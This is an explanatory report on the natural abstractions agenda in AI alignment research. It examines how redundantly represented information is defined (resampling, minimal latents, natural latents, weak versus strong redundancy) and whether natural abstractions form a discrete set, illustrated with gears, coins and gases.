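# Redundantly represented information and the idea of a discrete set of natural abstractions

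## What the natural abstractions agenda claims

The natural abstractions agenda is a line of research in AI alignment theory, begun by the independent researcher John Wentworth, about where concepts come from. It starts from the idea that the world makes some summaries of its details far more useful than others, so many different minds end up with roughly the same concepts, such as tree, temperature and gear. It adds two more specific ideas, that these shared concepts draw on information the world repeats in many places, and that they form a roughly discrete set, with gaps between one concept and the next. People easily confuse these two ideas, and it is not obvious how much of the second follows from the first and how much is a separate guess.

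### Abstraction as throwing information away

In this literature, an abstraction is a summary F(X), produced by applying some function F to a detailed system X, that keeps some of the information about X and discards the rest. For example, engineers summarise a running computer at several levels. At the lowest level, it is an enormous number of electrons moving through silicon. Almost none of that motion matters for what the machine does next, so someone who records only the voltages at various points on the chip can predict its behaviour nearly as well as someone who tracks every electron. Most people need even less detail. Since 0.01 volts and 0.02 volts both count as a logical zero, they can ignore the exact voltages and follow zeros and ones through logic gates. Each step loses a great deal of information but usually almost no predictive power, although noise in the wires occasionally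 produces a wrong output, and the logical description then fails.

Wentworth set out this view by December 2019 in *What is Abstraction?*, which defines an abstract model of a system as whatever keeps exactly the information needed to answer a given set of questions about it. A street map of New York, for example, leaves out the potholes but still gives the shortest route to Central Park. Wentworth saw that if the questions can be chosen to fit, anything counts as an abstraction of anything, so he proposed looking for large families of questions that all need roughly the same information. For a gas near equilibrium, the temperature, volume and number of particles are enough to predict other large-scale measurements such as pressure. A commenter on the post offered the contrasting case of DNA strings whose MD5 hash (a scrambled, fixed-length fingerprint of a text) is a prime number. This class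 is well defined, but hardly anyone has goals that depend on it.

A natural abstraction is one that a wide range of cognitive systems would come to use, where a cognitive system is anything that learns to predict its surroundings, such as a brain or a trained neural network. The argument that different systems will find the same abstractions useful is based on how information is lost over distance. A mouse running from a cat doesn't need to track how each of the cat's hairs moves, because noise swamps those effects long before they reach the mouse. Information about the cat's position and direction does reach the mouse, and would reach a dog or a camera just as well. Since most of what happens in one place never has a predictable effect anywhere else, even minds with quite different goals have a similar, small set of things worth knowing. In slides hosted by the Topos Institute, Wentworth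 adds that something like this must hold fairly often for science to work the way it does.

### The gear

The standard example is a spinning gear. Dividing the average velocity of the atoms in any small patch by the patch's distance from the axle gives the gear's angular velocity, the rate at which it turns. If the gear turns at 10 radians per second (about one and a half turns), a patch 2 centimetres from the axle moves at 20 centimetres per second and a patch 3 centimetres out moves at 30, so both patches give 10. Wentworth points out in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* that one can throw a patch away and still recover the rotation from the others. A single atom's velocity, by contrast, is nearly all heat jitter, which leaves no readable trace on the far side of the gear, so no one can work it out without looking at that atom.

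The patch must be big enough for the jitter to average out. Wentworth pictures patches of about a hundred atoms, which is too few if we take that number literally and use only a single snapshot. By the standard formula for thermal motion, an iron atom at room temperature moves at roughly 200 metres per second along any axis. Averaging over a hundred atoms leaves an error of about 20 metres per second, a hundred times the speed of the patch itself. Averaging over a speck half a micrometre across, which contains some ten billion atoms, reduces the error to a tolerable 2 millimetres per second or so. Whether the gear's rotation is available "everywhere" therefore depends on how small the patches are.

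### Measuring information

The agenda's claims use concepts from information theory, and one small example illustrates all the concepts needed. A bag holds two coins. One lands heads 90% of the time, and the other 10%. Someone draws a coin without looking and flips it twice.

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a variable is, in bits. The formula is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where the sum is over the possible values of X. Before anyone looks, the first flip is equally likely to be heads or tails, so its entropy is 1 bit.

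*Conditional entropy*, written H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty that remains about Y once X is known. If the first flip lands heads, the chance that the second also lands heads rises from 50% to 82%, and the entropy of the second flip given the first is 0.68 bits. A conditional entropy of zero means that X determines Y, as the number on a die determines whether it is even.

*Mutual information*, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), is how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. For the two flips, it is 1 − 0.68 = 0.32 bits.

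Two variables are *conditionally independent* given a third if, once the third is known, knowing one of them doesn't help predict the other. Once the person knows which coin it is, the first flip no longer helps predict the second, because the heads-heavy coin has a 90% chance of landing heads whatever happened before. The two flips share 0.32 bits of information only because both depend on which coin it is.

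Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, use a die of unknown bias in the same way. They also give the physical example of a gas at equilibrium, whose well-separated chunks are nearly independent of one another given the temperature. The coins also show how information comes to be repeated. One flip is weak evidence of which coin is being used, but after eleven flips a majority vote picks the wrong coin about three times in ten thousand. Two people who watch separate runs of eleven flips will therefore almost always agree about the coin, much as two people who inspect separate patches will agree about the gear.

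### The claims and how they relate

In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth divided his hypothesis into three claims: that the information about a physical system that is relevant far away fits in a summary much smaller than a full description of the system, that these summaries are the concepts humans use, and that a wide variety of minds converge on them. In March 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a review that divided the hypothesis further, separating a hypothesis about which abstractions minds use (group 1) from one about what those abstractions are mathematically (group 2). Five of their claims are most relevant to this report.

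- **1a.** Most cognitive systems learn abstractions from one common and relatively small pool of information.
- **1b.** The abstractions that most of them use form a roughly discrete set.
- **1c.** Most general-purpose cognitive systems are able to learn the same abstractions.
- **1d.** Humans and machine-learning models both belong to the class of systems that use natural abstractions.
- **2a.** Natural abstractions are functions of redundant information, that is, of information one can recover from many different parts of a system.

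The common pool claim (1a) is largely about which details no observer tracks. One observer may care about a gear's angular position and another about its mass or temperature, but none of them tracks how a particular atom inside it vibrates. A common pool alone gives no reason to expect discrete concepts. Two minds could track blends of the gear's speed and temperature in slightly different proportions, and both would still be drawing on the pool. Discreteness (1b) is the further claim that rules out such a continuous range of alternatives.

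A discrete set also would not guarantee that any two minds have much in common, since each might use a different part of it. An advanced AI could then work entirely with natural abstractions that no human understands. The claim about learnability (1c) addresses this. Someone who has never seen snow lacks the concept, but learns it from very few examples once snow appears. Chan, Lang and Jenner interpret the claim to mean that general-purpose minds can learn natural abstractions in general this way, except those too complex for a given mind to hold. The claim about humans and machine-learning models (1d) is that both of these systems, the two kinds people care about most, use natural abstractions. It allows for many natural abstractions that no human has yet used.

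Redundancy (2a) describes what the common pool consists of. Being a function of redundant information is necessary for an abstraction to be natural, but not sufficient. For example, suppose a gear has four possible speeds and two possible temperatures, and that any patch reveals both. The gear then has eight combined states, which can be sorted into groups in 4,140 different ways. Each sorting is an abstraction and a function of redundant information. One sorting is speed and another is temperature, but most of the rest are like one that groups "fastest and cold" with "slowest and hot". Claim 2a is consistent with all 4,140 being natural, or with only two of them being natural.

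Discreteness does not imply redundancy either. Minds might share a discrete set of concepts because they have similar brains or similar training, whether or not the world repeats the relevant information. The two properties are logically separate, so deriving discreteness from redundancy requires a further premise.

Claim 2a also depends on the fact that most information in the physical world is not redundant, which Chan, Lang and Jenner list separately. If every atom's velocity could be read from everywhere, restricting attention to redundant information would exclude nothing. Following Wentworth, they argue that it excludes a lot because influences travel only through neighbouring regions, and noise and chaos destroy most of the detail on the way.

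The word "most" is a weak point in these claims because, while the relevant class of minds remains vague, a defender can count any mind that lacks an expected concept as an exception. Wentworth's working guess in 2023 was that the class consists of distributed systems shaped by local selection pressures. This would include evolved organisms and trained networks, but it has no sharp boundary.

### From blog posts to theorems

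The early posts, from 2019 and 2020, treated abstraction mainly as the information that remains relevant at a distance. In April 2021 Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis. Its eventual goal was an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would take any environment, identify the abstractions in it and write them out in a standard format. One could then run it on the real world and check whether it identified human concepts.

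The work turned to theory later in 2021 with the telephone theorem, named after the children's game of passing a whispered message down a line. In a May 2022 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, AXRP's *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth explained that the only information that stays relevant over long distances is information that survives each further step almost perfectly. He then moved from distance to redundancy, which does not require defining in advance what counts as far away.

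Experiments lagged behind the theory. Wentworth reported in 2022 that an attempt to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple grid-based simulation, had basically failed, while a more limited attempt inside an image-generating network had gone quite well. He had not written up either one. Chan, Lang and Jenner found it worrying that almost two years after the announcement there had been no major empirical test of what Wentworth regards as an empirical claim. Wentworth granted much of their critique, including that he had overstated what some of his theorems showed. But he defended the pace, arguing that without the details he was still working out, an experimenter could not be sure of measuring the right thing.

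The September 2025 paper by Wentworth and Lorell is the most developed statement of the theory. They consider two agents who make identical predictions about some observations but may explain them with different internal variables, and prove when one agent's variable must be computable from the other's. The result concerns translation between minds, with explicit error bounds, and does not address whether the set of natural abstractions is discrete. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, puts the effort at between one and ten full-time researchers and names Paul Colognese and Sam Eisenstat alongside Wentworth and Lorell.

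### Why interpretability researchers care

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a trained neural network represent. A researcher might look at a sample of the images that activate a unit, see trees, and label the unit "tree". But "tree or lamp post" and "tall thing with a rough surface" may fit the same sample. If the network's concepts come from a discrete set, the researcher knows what kind of thing to look for and has far fewer rival labels to rule out. Ten yes-or-no examples can in principle single out one concept among a thousand, because each well-chosen example halves the list. Without any restriction, the researcher would need a yes-or-no answer for every possible image, even in a toy case. There are 16 possible images of four black-or-white pixels and 65,536 ways to divide them into "yes" and "no", and identifying the right division takes all 16 answers.

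On the AXRP podcast, Wentworth applied the same reasoning to infants, who learn "apple" from one or two examples even though the number of possible apple-classifiers for a full-sized image is beyond astronomical. Something must narrow the possibilities before they see the first example, and he thinks natural abstractions are the obvious candidate. A strong bias towards some concepts over others would also narrow the possibilities, even if concepts varied continuously.

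Two minds can also hold the same information in very different forms. Wentworth noted in the interview that a system could perform optimally while encrypting all its inputs and decrypting its outputs, with apparent noise in between. Such a system would have the concept of a tree in the information-theoretic sense, but an interpretability researcher would never find it. Wentworth expects selection for robust solutions to make such systems rare in practice, but that is an expectation about training and does not follow from the definitions of entropy and mutual information.

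Chan, Lang and Jenner doubted that interpretability needs a theory of abstraction as much as Wentworth believes, because researchers already check what a network's parts mean by tracing how it transforms its inputs. Wentworth answered that this method works for small circuits, such as the edge detectors in early layers of image networks, but fails in the later layers. One of the three agreed about the later layers but was unsure how the theory would help in practice. He guessed that a researcher would first find a part of the network that holds some natural abstraction, and then use a few examples to tell which one it is.

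## What it means for information to be redundantly represented

The claim that natural abstractions are functions of redundant information needs a definition of "redundant" that specifies how many parts of a system must reveal the same thing, and how precisely. Wentworth has worked with three definitions since 2022. They agree when the parts match perfectly but give different results as soon as there is any noise, as a small example shows.

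Suppose two parts, X1 and X2, each take a value from 1 to 4, where 1 and 2 form the low block and 3 and 4 form the high block. The two parts always fall in the same block, and the eight pairs this allows are equally likely. Someone who sees that X1 is 3 knows only that X2 is equally likely to be 3 or 4. Each part has 2 bits of entropy, and seeing the other part reduces that to 1 bit, so the two share 1 bit, which is the block label ("low" or "high").

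### What survives resampling

*Resampling* a part of a system means discarding its value and drawing a new one at random, using its probabilities given the current values of all the other parts. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* defines redundant information as the information that survives repeated resampling of the parts, one at a time. If X⁰ denotes the starting values and X^∞ the values after infinitely many redraws, the amount of redundant information is their mutual information, I(X⁰; X^∞).

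Suppose the example starts at X1 = 3 and X2 = 4. We discard the 3 and redraw X1 given X2. Since X2 is in the high block, the new X1 is 3 or 4 with equal chance. We then discard X2, redraw it given the new X1, and keep alternating. After a few rounds, the pair could be any of the four high pairs, but it can never leave the high block. Only the block label is preserved, so I(X⁰; X^∞) is 1 bit.

Wentworth introduces the idea with an example in which one genome is removed from a large collection of human genomes and redrawn based on the rest. The new genome matches the others wherever they all agree, and where a tenth of them carry a mutation, it has about a 10% chance of carrying it too. Repeating this preserves information about human genomes in general but soon erases any particular person's sequence.

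Redrawing requires probabilities, and a commenter on the post asked whose probabilities these are. If the physical world contains no randomness, they describe some observer's uncertainty, and the resulting abstractions may depend on the observer. Elsewhere in the discussion, Wentworth said that he does the calculation inside a "God's eye" model of the world, and that he expects an agent living in that world can usefully measure only the world's natural abstractions. This explains what he is computing, but two analysts with different models of the same gear could still get different answers.

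### The smallest variable that explains the overlap

In December 2022 Wentworth approached the same idea from the learner's side. An observer who notices that the parts resemble one another looks for a latent variable to explain why. A good explanation is a *mediator*, a variable that makes the parts independent once the observer knows its value. The block label is a mediator, because someone who knows that the block is high learns nothing more about X2 from seeing that X1 is 3.

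But the complete list of values is also a mediator, since it leaves nothing to predict, and it is useless as a concept. Wentworth therefore asked for the *minimal latent*, a mediator whose information about the parts is all contained in every other mediator.

This definition implies redundancy. X1 is trivially a mediator between X1 and X2, because once X1 is known, X2 can't provide any more information about it. X2 is a mediator for the same reason. The minimal latent must therefore be recoverable from either X1 or X2 by itself, and in the example the only such information is the block label. With more than two parts, a single part usually isn't a mediator, but all the parts except one, taken together, always are, so the minimal latent must be recoverable whichever part is missing.

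A minimal latent does not always exist. Wentworth argued that one exists exactly when the parts are independent given the information that is perfectly redundant among them. This condition can easily fail. For example, if the concept of a tree covers only what is true of trees in general, two oaks resemble each other more than the concept explains, because they are both oaks.

### Natural latents

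Wentworth and Lorell treat redundancy and mediation as separate conditions. A latent variable Λ meets the redundancy condition if H(Λ|Xi) ≤ ε for every part Xi, meaning that someone who sees any single part has at most ε bits of uncertainty left about Λ. They call such a variable a "redund" and give the example of a bicycle's colour, which one can see in any small patch of the bicycle in a photograph. A *natural latent* must also be a mediator, to within a similar error. For two parts, that means I(X1;X2|Λ) ≤ ε.

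When ε is zero, there must be functions f1 and f2 that compute Λ from X1 and X2 respectively and always give the same answer, f1(X1) = f2(X2). In the example, both functions turn 1 and 2 into "low" and 3 and 4 into "high". Redundancy alone is a weak requirement. A variable that always equals 7 meets it, because the variable has no entropy and so can be computed from any part. Mediation rules out such a constant, since it does not explain the bit that X1 and X2 share.

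*Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic Deterministic Natural* uses a looser redundancy condition, I(X2;Λ|X1) ≤ ε and the same with the parts swapped. This requires only that someone who has seen one part would learn almost nothing more about Λ from the other. If Λ is a function of the parts, the two versions give the same number. They differ when Λ contains noise of its own. For example, if Λ is the block label plus a private coin flip, neither part reveals the flip, so H(Λ|X1) is 1 bit. But X2 adds no information about the flip, so the looser condition holds with no error. The post leaves unproved the conjecture that a variable satisfying the looser condition can always be replaced by one satisfying the stricter condition with little extra error.

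### One percent of noise

If 1% of the probability moves to the eight pairs that cross the blocks, such as (1,3), and the other 99% stays spread evenly over the original eight, the parts fall in different blocks 1% of the time. Their mutual information barely changes, but they no longer share any redundant information under any exact definition.

| | No noise | 1% of probability across blocks |
|---|---|---|
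| Mutual information, I(X1;X2) | 1 bit | 0.92 bits |
| Information surviving endless resampling | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Exact minimal latent | the block label | none exists |
| Exact natural latent | the block label | none exists |
| Uncertainty about X1's label after seeing X2 | 0 bits | 0.081 bits |

Under resampling, each redraw now has a 1% chance of landing in the wrong block, and the next redraw copies the mistake. If the redraws alternate between the two parts, the correlation between the newest label and the starting label after t redraws is 0.98^t. It halves about every 34 redraws, falls to 0.13 after a hundred, and approaches zero as the redraws continue.

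The minimal latent and the exact natural latent fail for a different reason. All sixteen pairs (x1, x2) are now possible, so a variable that one can compute exactly from either part must satisfy f1(x1) = f2(x2) for all of them, and only a constant does. A constant isn't a mediator here because it leaves the 0.92 bits that the parts share unexplained.

Information theorists knew about this fragility long before the natural abstractions agenda. In 1973 Peter Gács and János Körner studied what is now known as Gács–Körner common information, the entropy of the largest variable that each of two parts determines exactly. It can be found by drawing a line between a value of X1 and a value of X2 whenever the pair can occur, then identifying the clusters of connected values. The noiseless example has two clusters, the low values and the high values, so the common information is 1 bit. A single line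 between the clusters merges them, so moving even a trillionth of the probability to pairs that link them would lower the common information to zero, as would moving 1%.

Gács and Körner also showed that the exact notion still fails with more data. Suppose two people watch a hundred independent draws of the noisy pair, one seeing every X1 and the other every X2, and each writes down the list of block labels. Their lists match completely only 37% of the time. By the 1973 theorem, no method would let them extract a steady number of shared bits per draw while their chance of disagreeing shrinks to zero. Each draw has a new label and brings a new chance of error, whereas repeated flips of the same unknown coin keep adding evidence about one hidden fact.

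Real systems nearly always have some noise of this kind. *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, a post offering prize money for a result about redundant variables, therefore calls the exact conditions "too restrictive to be of much practical relevance".

### Redundancy as a matter of degree

The definition of a natural latent handles noise well because it includes a tolerance, ε. In the noisy example, X1 determines its own block label exactly, and X2 determines that same label to within 0.081 bits. The label is also a perfect mediator, since a part's position within its block is still random. So the label of X1 is a natural latent with ε = 0.081. The label of X2 is also a natural latent with the same ε, but the two labels disagree 1% of the time. Allowing for error therefore allows a family of nearly identical variables where the exact definition would give one.

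In a larger example from Wentworth and Lorell, someone flips a coin of unknown bias a thousand times, notes whether most of the flips were heads, and then does the same with another thousand flips. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, knowing the second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. Most of that uncertainty comes from the rare coins whose bias is within about three percentage points of one half. The exact bias is not redundant, because no finite number of flips can reveal all of its decimal places, but a rounded version of it is.

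For resampling, the natural way to allow for error is to ask how long information lasts. Wentworth acknowledges that endless resampling erases all information in a finite system where every combination of values has some chance of occurring. But the time this takes often grows exponentially with the number of parts, so in a large system a lot of information survives any number of steps one could actually run.

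The two-block example behaves this way when it has more parts. Suppose a hidden fair coin chooses a block and each part falls in that block 99.5% of the time, so any two parts still disagree about 1% of the time. Each redraw applies to a part chosen at random. With two parts, the correlation with the starting label halves in about 70 redraws. With five parts, this takes roughly 12,000 redraws, and with ten parts, roughly 900 million. A redrawn part nearly always lands in the same block as most of the others, so the label changes only if about half of the parts are in the wrong block at the same time.

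Some information becomes durable more slowly. Wentworth also considers a stick and N measurements of its length, each with a typical error of σ. Each round redraws the length from the measurements, then redraws all the measurements from the new length. After T rounds, the average measurement has drifted by about σ√(2T/N). With 10,000 measurements and errors of a millimetre, the drift is a tenth of a millimetre after 50 rounds and a centimetre after 500,000. The information's lifetime therefore grows only in proportion to the number of measurements.

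Wentworth avoids choosing a cut-off by assuming infinitely many parts, which makes the lifetime infinite as well. But the result then depends on whether the number of parts or the number of redraws goes to infinity first. He says he mostly ignores this problem and hopes a mathematician will clean it up. A commenter added that the surviving information in an infinite system may also be infinite, so a short summary is not guaranteed. For practical purposes, it seems more useful to require a lifetime that is long compared with the time anyone cares about, even though this makes redundancy a matter of degree.

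### How to measure the error

The usefulness of an approximate definition depends on how it measures error, and the choice of measure has caused problems. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published an apparent proof that approximate redundancy survives resampling, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. The result concerns a latent variable Λ that is redundant in the looser sense, meaning that X1 and X2 are each as informative about Λ alone as they are together, to within ε. Λ is then replaced by a new variable drawn using only X2. According to the paper, once X1 is known, X2 adds at most 9ε of information about the replacement. The two-block example is well within this bound. If Λ is the label of X1, the original error is 0.081 bits and the replacement's error is about 0.06 bits.

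About two months later, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood reported a counterexample in the discussion of *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. They soon found a family of counterexamples in which the new error can be any number of times larger than the old one. These cases put nearly all the probability on one outcome and give others probabilities as small as 10⁻⁹⁰.

The post measures error with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two sets of probabilities. The attempted proof replaced it with an ordinary geometric distance, which works only when the ratios are close to one. The distance between 10⁻⁹⁰ and 10⁻⁹¹ is tiny, but one is ten times the other. While investigating, Wentworth and Lorell thought there was a more than 80% chance that this was a fatal flaw in a large part of their theory.

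They recovered a weaker result in the same discussion. If one redraws Λ using X1 alone and then redraws that replacement using X2 alone, the total departure from the original probabilities is at most the sum of the departures from redrawing the original Λ using each part separately. So if both of those departures are small, the total after these two steps is also small.

Lorell then proved a version of the original claim, covering both redundancy and mediation, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025). The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each set of probabilities with the average of the two, so it cannot exceed 1 bit and tiny probabilities cannot dominate it. The idea of approximate redundancy still holds, but whether a variable stays approximately redundant after a redraw can depend on how heavily the chosen divergence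 penalises mistakes about extremely rare events.

### Any one part, or all but one

With three or more parts, "recoverable from the others" can mean two things. *Strong redundancy* means that any one part is enough to recover the information. *Weak redundancy* means that the information is recoverable whichever single part is missing, that is, H(Λ|X≠i) ≤ ε for every i, where X≠i stands for all the parts except Xi. With only two parts the conditions are the same, because removing one part leaves one.

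Resampling one part at a time preserves weakly redundant information, and the minimal latent must also be weakly redundant. Wentworth and Lorell now define natural latents to be strongly redundant. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* notes that this condition is stronger than the one in previous posts.

The difference between weak and strong redundancy can be large. Suppose there are a hundred parts and each falls in the chosen block 70% of the time. Someone who sees a single part is wrong about the label 30% of the time, which leaves 0.88 of the label's 1 bit of uncertainty. But a majority vote among any 99 of the parts is wrong only about 16 times in a million. The label is therefore weakly redundant to a very good approximation, but far from strongly redundant.

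If we divide the same hundred parts into two bundles of fifty, a majority vote within either bundle is wrong about one time in 600. The label is therefore strongly redundant when we treat each bundle as a single part, though the system hasn't changed. Wentworth and Lorell recommend this kind of bundling for a thousand rolls of an unknown die, which they split into two batches of 500. The patches of the gear are likewise bundles of atoms.

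We therefore can't say how redundant something is until we have said what the parts are. Wentworth thinks physics mostly settles this, because influences travel between neighbouring regions, so it would make no sense to define a "part" by mixing together five distant patches of space. One author of the 2023 review was not convinced, because physicists often describe a set of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's displacement from it, which mixes all the particles together.

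### Exact copies

If a gear has a perfect replica, identical down to the jitter of each atom, every detail of the gear exists in exactly two places. When the parts are the individual atoms, discarding any one atom loses no information, because its state can be recovered from its counterpart. The whole microscopic state is therefore weakly redundant and persists however many times the atoms are resampled, even though abstraction should discard this detail.

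Strong redundancy gives the opposite answer, because a single atom carries information only about its own state and its twin's. But if the parts are the two whole gears, every detail is strongly redundant too, because either gear is enough to determine the other. The stronger condition therefore helps only if one also chooses the parts sensibly.

Wentworth recognised that information shared by only two parts is a problem. For infinite systems, he proposed counting only information that remains recoverable after any finite set of parts is discarded. This excludes a detail with only two copies, because both can be discarded. He later suggested resampling small groups of parts together, which also works in finite systems. With a thousand atoms in 500 matching pairs, redrawing two random atoms at once selects a matching pair about once in a thousand tries. Each time, the detail that pair shared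 is permanently lost, so all 500 details eventually disappear. How many copies are enough depends on the size of the group. Redrawing two atoms at a time would still preserve a detail with three copies, and the mathematics does not determine the right number.

### The number three

Photographs of a bowl of three apples, taken from five angles, all show how many apples there are, so the number is redundant information in the ordinary sense. The concept of three is harder to account for. Suppose two bowls each hold between one and four apples, chosen independently. Knowing the number in one bowl doesn't help predict the number in the other, so their mutual information is zero, but the concept of three is equally useful for describing both.

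Arithmetic facts, such as three being prime, are certain and so have zero entropy. By the formulas above, every part of the universe "determines" them, so the definitions do not distinguish the number three from any other constant.

Wentworth's theory can account for the information that pencils share. Someone who doesn't know what pencils are like can learn from any one pencil that they have a graphite core inside wood, and then apply this to the others. The pencils share this information because the person started out uncertain. A person who is unsure about arithmetic might likewise learn from three stones that three things don't divide into two equal groups, and apply that to apples. Describing this would require probabilities for mathematical facts, which Wentworth lists among the extensions his theory still needs. In the comments on *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, he also said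 he expects to need more than mutual information to handle mathematical abstractions, though he guesses most of the structure will carry over.

### The dog and its atoms

The agenda aims to explain everyday concepts such as "dog", but at the level of atoms this concept fails the strong condition badly. A commenter told Wentworth that whatever a single atom is doing, it could equally well be part of a dog, a cat or an elephant. Larger pieces sometimes help, and a fragment of DNA may be enough to identify the animal. But the commenter also described a precisely engineered nanomachine in which the position of any one appendage fits several different activities, so no one could tell from a small piece what the whole machine is doing.

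*Synergistic* information exists only in the combination of parts. For example, a light might have two switches and be on when exactly one of them is up. If each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, one switch alone gives no information about whether the light is on, but the two together determine it. The light's state is the exclusive or (XOR) of the two switches.

Partial information decomposition, a branch of information theory, divides what several sources reveal about a chosen target into redundant, unique and synergistic information. *Partial information decomposition* (2024) characterises one measure of redundancy as the information that best predicts the target without revealing which source it came from. This approach requires choosing the target in advance, whereas Wentworth hopes to discover which targets are worth choosing. Daniel C nevertheless applies the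 decomposition to a natural latent over two parts in *Daniel C's Shortform*, and finds that the unique and synergistic information together come to at most 2ε. A natural latent therefore has almost no synergistic information by definition, but the information that something is a dog is mostly synergistic when the sources are individual atoms.

One solution is to choose different parts. In a video of a dog, for example, each frame is a part, and any one frame shows that the animal is a dog. The commenter thought this answer was unambitious because it doesn't explain how a dog relates to what it is made of.

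Wentworth agreed that strong redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday concepts. He thought weak redundancy was too weak, because one can remove far more than a single atom and still recognise the dog. Intuitively, he suggested, the condition should be something like recognising the dog from most random subsets containing 2% of its atoms (about 4 × 10²⁵ atoms for a 20-kilogram dog). He hoped to show that the parts must then be nearly independent given the concept, or at least have some similarly simple structure, with an error that shrinks as that percentage shrinks.

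He also pointed out that the simple version of this fails, because XOR can be used to hide information so that any 2% of the parts reveal it and any smaller number reveal nothing about it. For example, to hide one secret bit among three parts so that any two reveal it, we can draw a random bit for each pair and give it to one member. The other member gets the same bit if the secret is 0, or the opposite bit if it is 1. Comparing the two bits for any pair reveals the secret, but a single part holds only random bits.

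The same trick works for every group of 20 among 1,000 parts, with the last member's bit chosen so that the group's XOR equals the secret. Any 20 parts then reveal the secret, as the 2% rule requires, but no part carries its own evidence of it, the way each patch of a gear carries evidence of the rotation. The 20 parts also depend on one another even given the secret, because the secret and any 19 of a group's bits determine the last one.

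Wentworth noted that the XOR construction requires enormous parts. With 1,000 parts, each one belongs to about 7 × 10³⁹ groups of 20 and needs a bit for every group. He suggested that the idea might therefore still hold if the parts are limited to a reasonable size.

The limit would have to be very tight, however, because a secret can be hidden with far less information in each part. In a scheme published by the cryptographer Adi Shamir in 1979, the secret is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, and each part holds one other point on the line. Two points fix the line, while one point is compatible with every possible secret. A curve of higher degree can require 20 points instead of two, and each of the 1,000 parts then holds only about 10 bits. A dog's atoms are presumably not arranged like a secret code, so a workable definition may need an assumption about how physical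 systems spread information, as well as about how much each part can hold.

The commenter suggested building up abstractions in levels. Molecules would be abstractions over atoms, and each higher level would be an abstraction over the one just below, so no one would have to get from atoms to dogs in a single step. The commenter admitted that this didn't quite work yet either, and Wentworth said that he and his collaborators were actively working on the problem.

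## What it means for the set of abstractions to be discrete

Wentworth gave his plainest statement of the discreteness claim in a comment on his 2021 project announcement. He wrote that no natural abstraction is "arbitrarily close" to another, so anyone who points closely enough to one makes clear which one they mean. If two people both have an intuitive notion of snow, for example, their notions are either the same or clearly different. Wentworth and Lorell compare a mind's choice of abstractions to taking books off a shelf whose contents the environment determines. Two readers may take different books, but neither can take something partway between two books.

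### Blending speed and temperature

Chan, Lang and Jenner use the gear to illustrate what the claim rules out. Someone could combine the gear's angular velocity ω and temperature T into a single quantity, ω^α·T^β, where α and β are any two numbers, and track only that. With both exponents at 1, the quantity is 3,000 for a gear turning at 10 radians per second at 300 kelvin, and also for one turning at 12 radians per second at 250 kelvin, so someone who tracked only this product couldn't tell the two gears apart. If β rises to 1.01, the values become 3,176 and 3,170, which are just different enough to distinguish the gears.

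A score can blend speed and temperature by raising each to a power and multiplying the results. Doubling both exponents squares the score. Because the score is positive, we can undo the squaring, so the two blends are equivalent variables. Only the ratio of the exponents matters, and it can take any value, so the blends form a continuous range from pure speed to pure temperature. Every blend is a function of redundant information. The discreteness claim is that most minds nevertheless track speed and temperature, and not the blends in between.

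A blend can be natural, however. The pressure of an ideal gas is proportional to its density multiplied by its temperature, a blend in which both exponents are 1. Wentworth and Lorell describe two pistons that push against each other until their pressures match, although the gases inside may have different temperatures and densities. If one gas is at 300 kelvin and the other is at 600 kelvin with half the density, density times temperature is the same on both sides, but density squared times temperature is twice as large in the cooler gas. Pressure is the only member of this continuous family of blends that can be read from either piston.

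It does so only approximately. If we raise the density exponent to 1.01, the two sides differ by 0.7%, which is too small for a rough instrument to detect. For the gear, something in the world would have to single out pure speed and pure temperature in a similar way. Whether any theorem guarantees this is a separate question.

### What the claim does not require

A discrete set of abstractions can contain abstractions with continuous values. Temperature can take any value in a range, yet there may be no slightly different concept that would serve as well. Conversely, "hotter than 25 °C" has only two values, yes and no, but it belongs to a continuous family of abstractions, one for each possible threshold.

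A discrete set needn't be small either. The set of whole numbers, for example, is discrete and infinite. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's explanation of natural latents pointed out that any group of dogs with something extra in common, such as grey dogs with three legs, seems to have its own natural latent. If so, there would be an enormous number of natural latents, but that wouldn't tell us how far apart they are.

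Any finite set of abstractions is discrete in the literal sense that no two members are arbitrarily close, because a finite set has a smallest gap. A computer that stores temperatures to fifteen decimal places has only finitely many versions of "hot", but for practical purposes they form a continuum. Calling the abstractions discrete is informative only if it means that the gaps are large compared with something else.

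Discreteness is also separate from low dimension. Each blend of speed and temperature is a single number, and specifying which blend it is takes only one more number (the ratio of the exponents), but the family of blends is still continuous. An abstraction can also have no close neighbours and be as large as the consensus genome of dogs, the sequence typical of the species, which Wentworth and Lorell put at about 1.2 gigabytes.

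A set of abstractions can be discrete even if its categories have blurred boundaries. If everyone would call the same wolf hybrid "about half dog", they share one concept of a dog. Sharp boundaries aren't enough to make a set discrete, since "hotter than 25 °C" has a sharp boundary but is nearly the same concept as "hotter than 24.9 °C" or "hotter than 25.1 °C".

Finally, the set of abstractions could be discrete even if different minds use different ones. *Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the claim that a wide variety of minds converge on the same abstractions. If that criticism is right, there could still be gaps between the abstractions those minds use.

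### How much ambiguity is allowed

Chan, Lang and Jenner don't expect perfect discreteness. Minds with different values or surroundings may do best with slightly different versions of an abstraction, so each one will be somewhat ambiguous. The discreteness claim requires this ambiguity to be small enough that neighbouring abstractions don't blend into each other.

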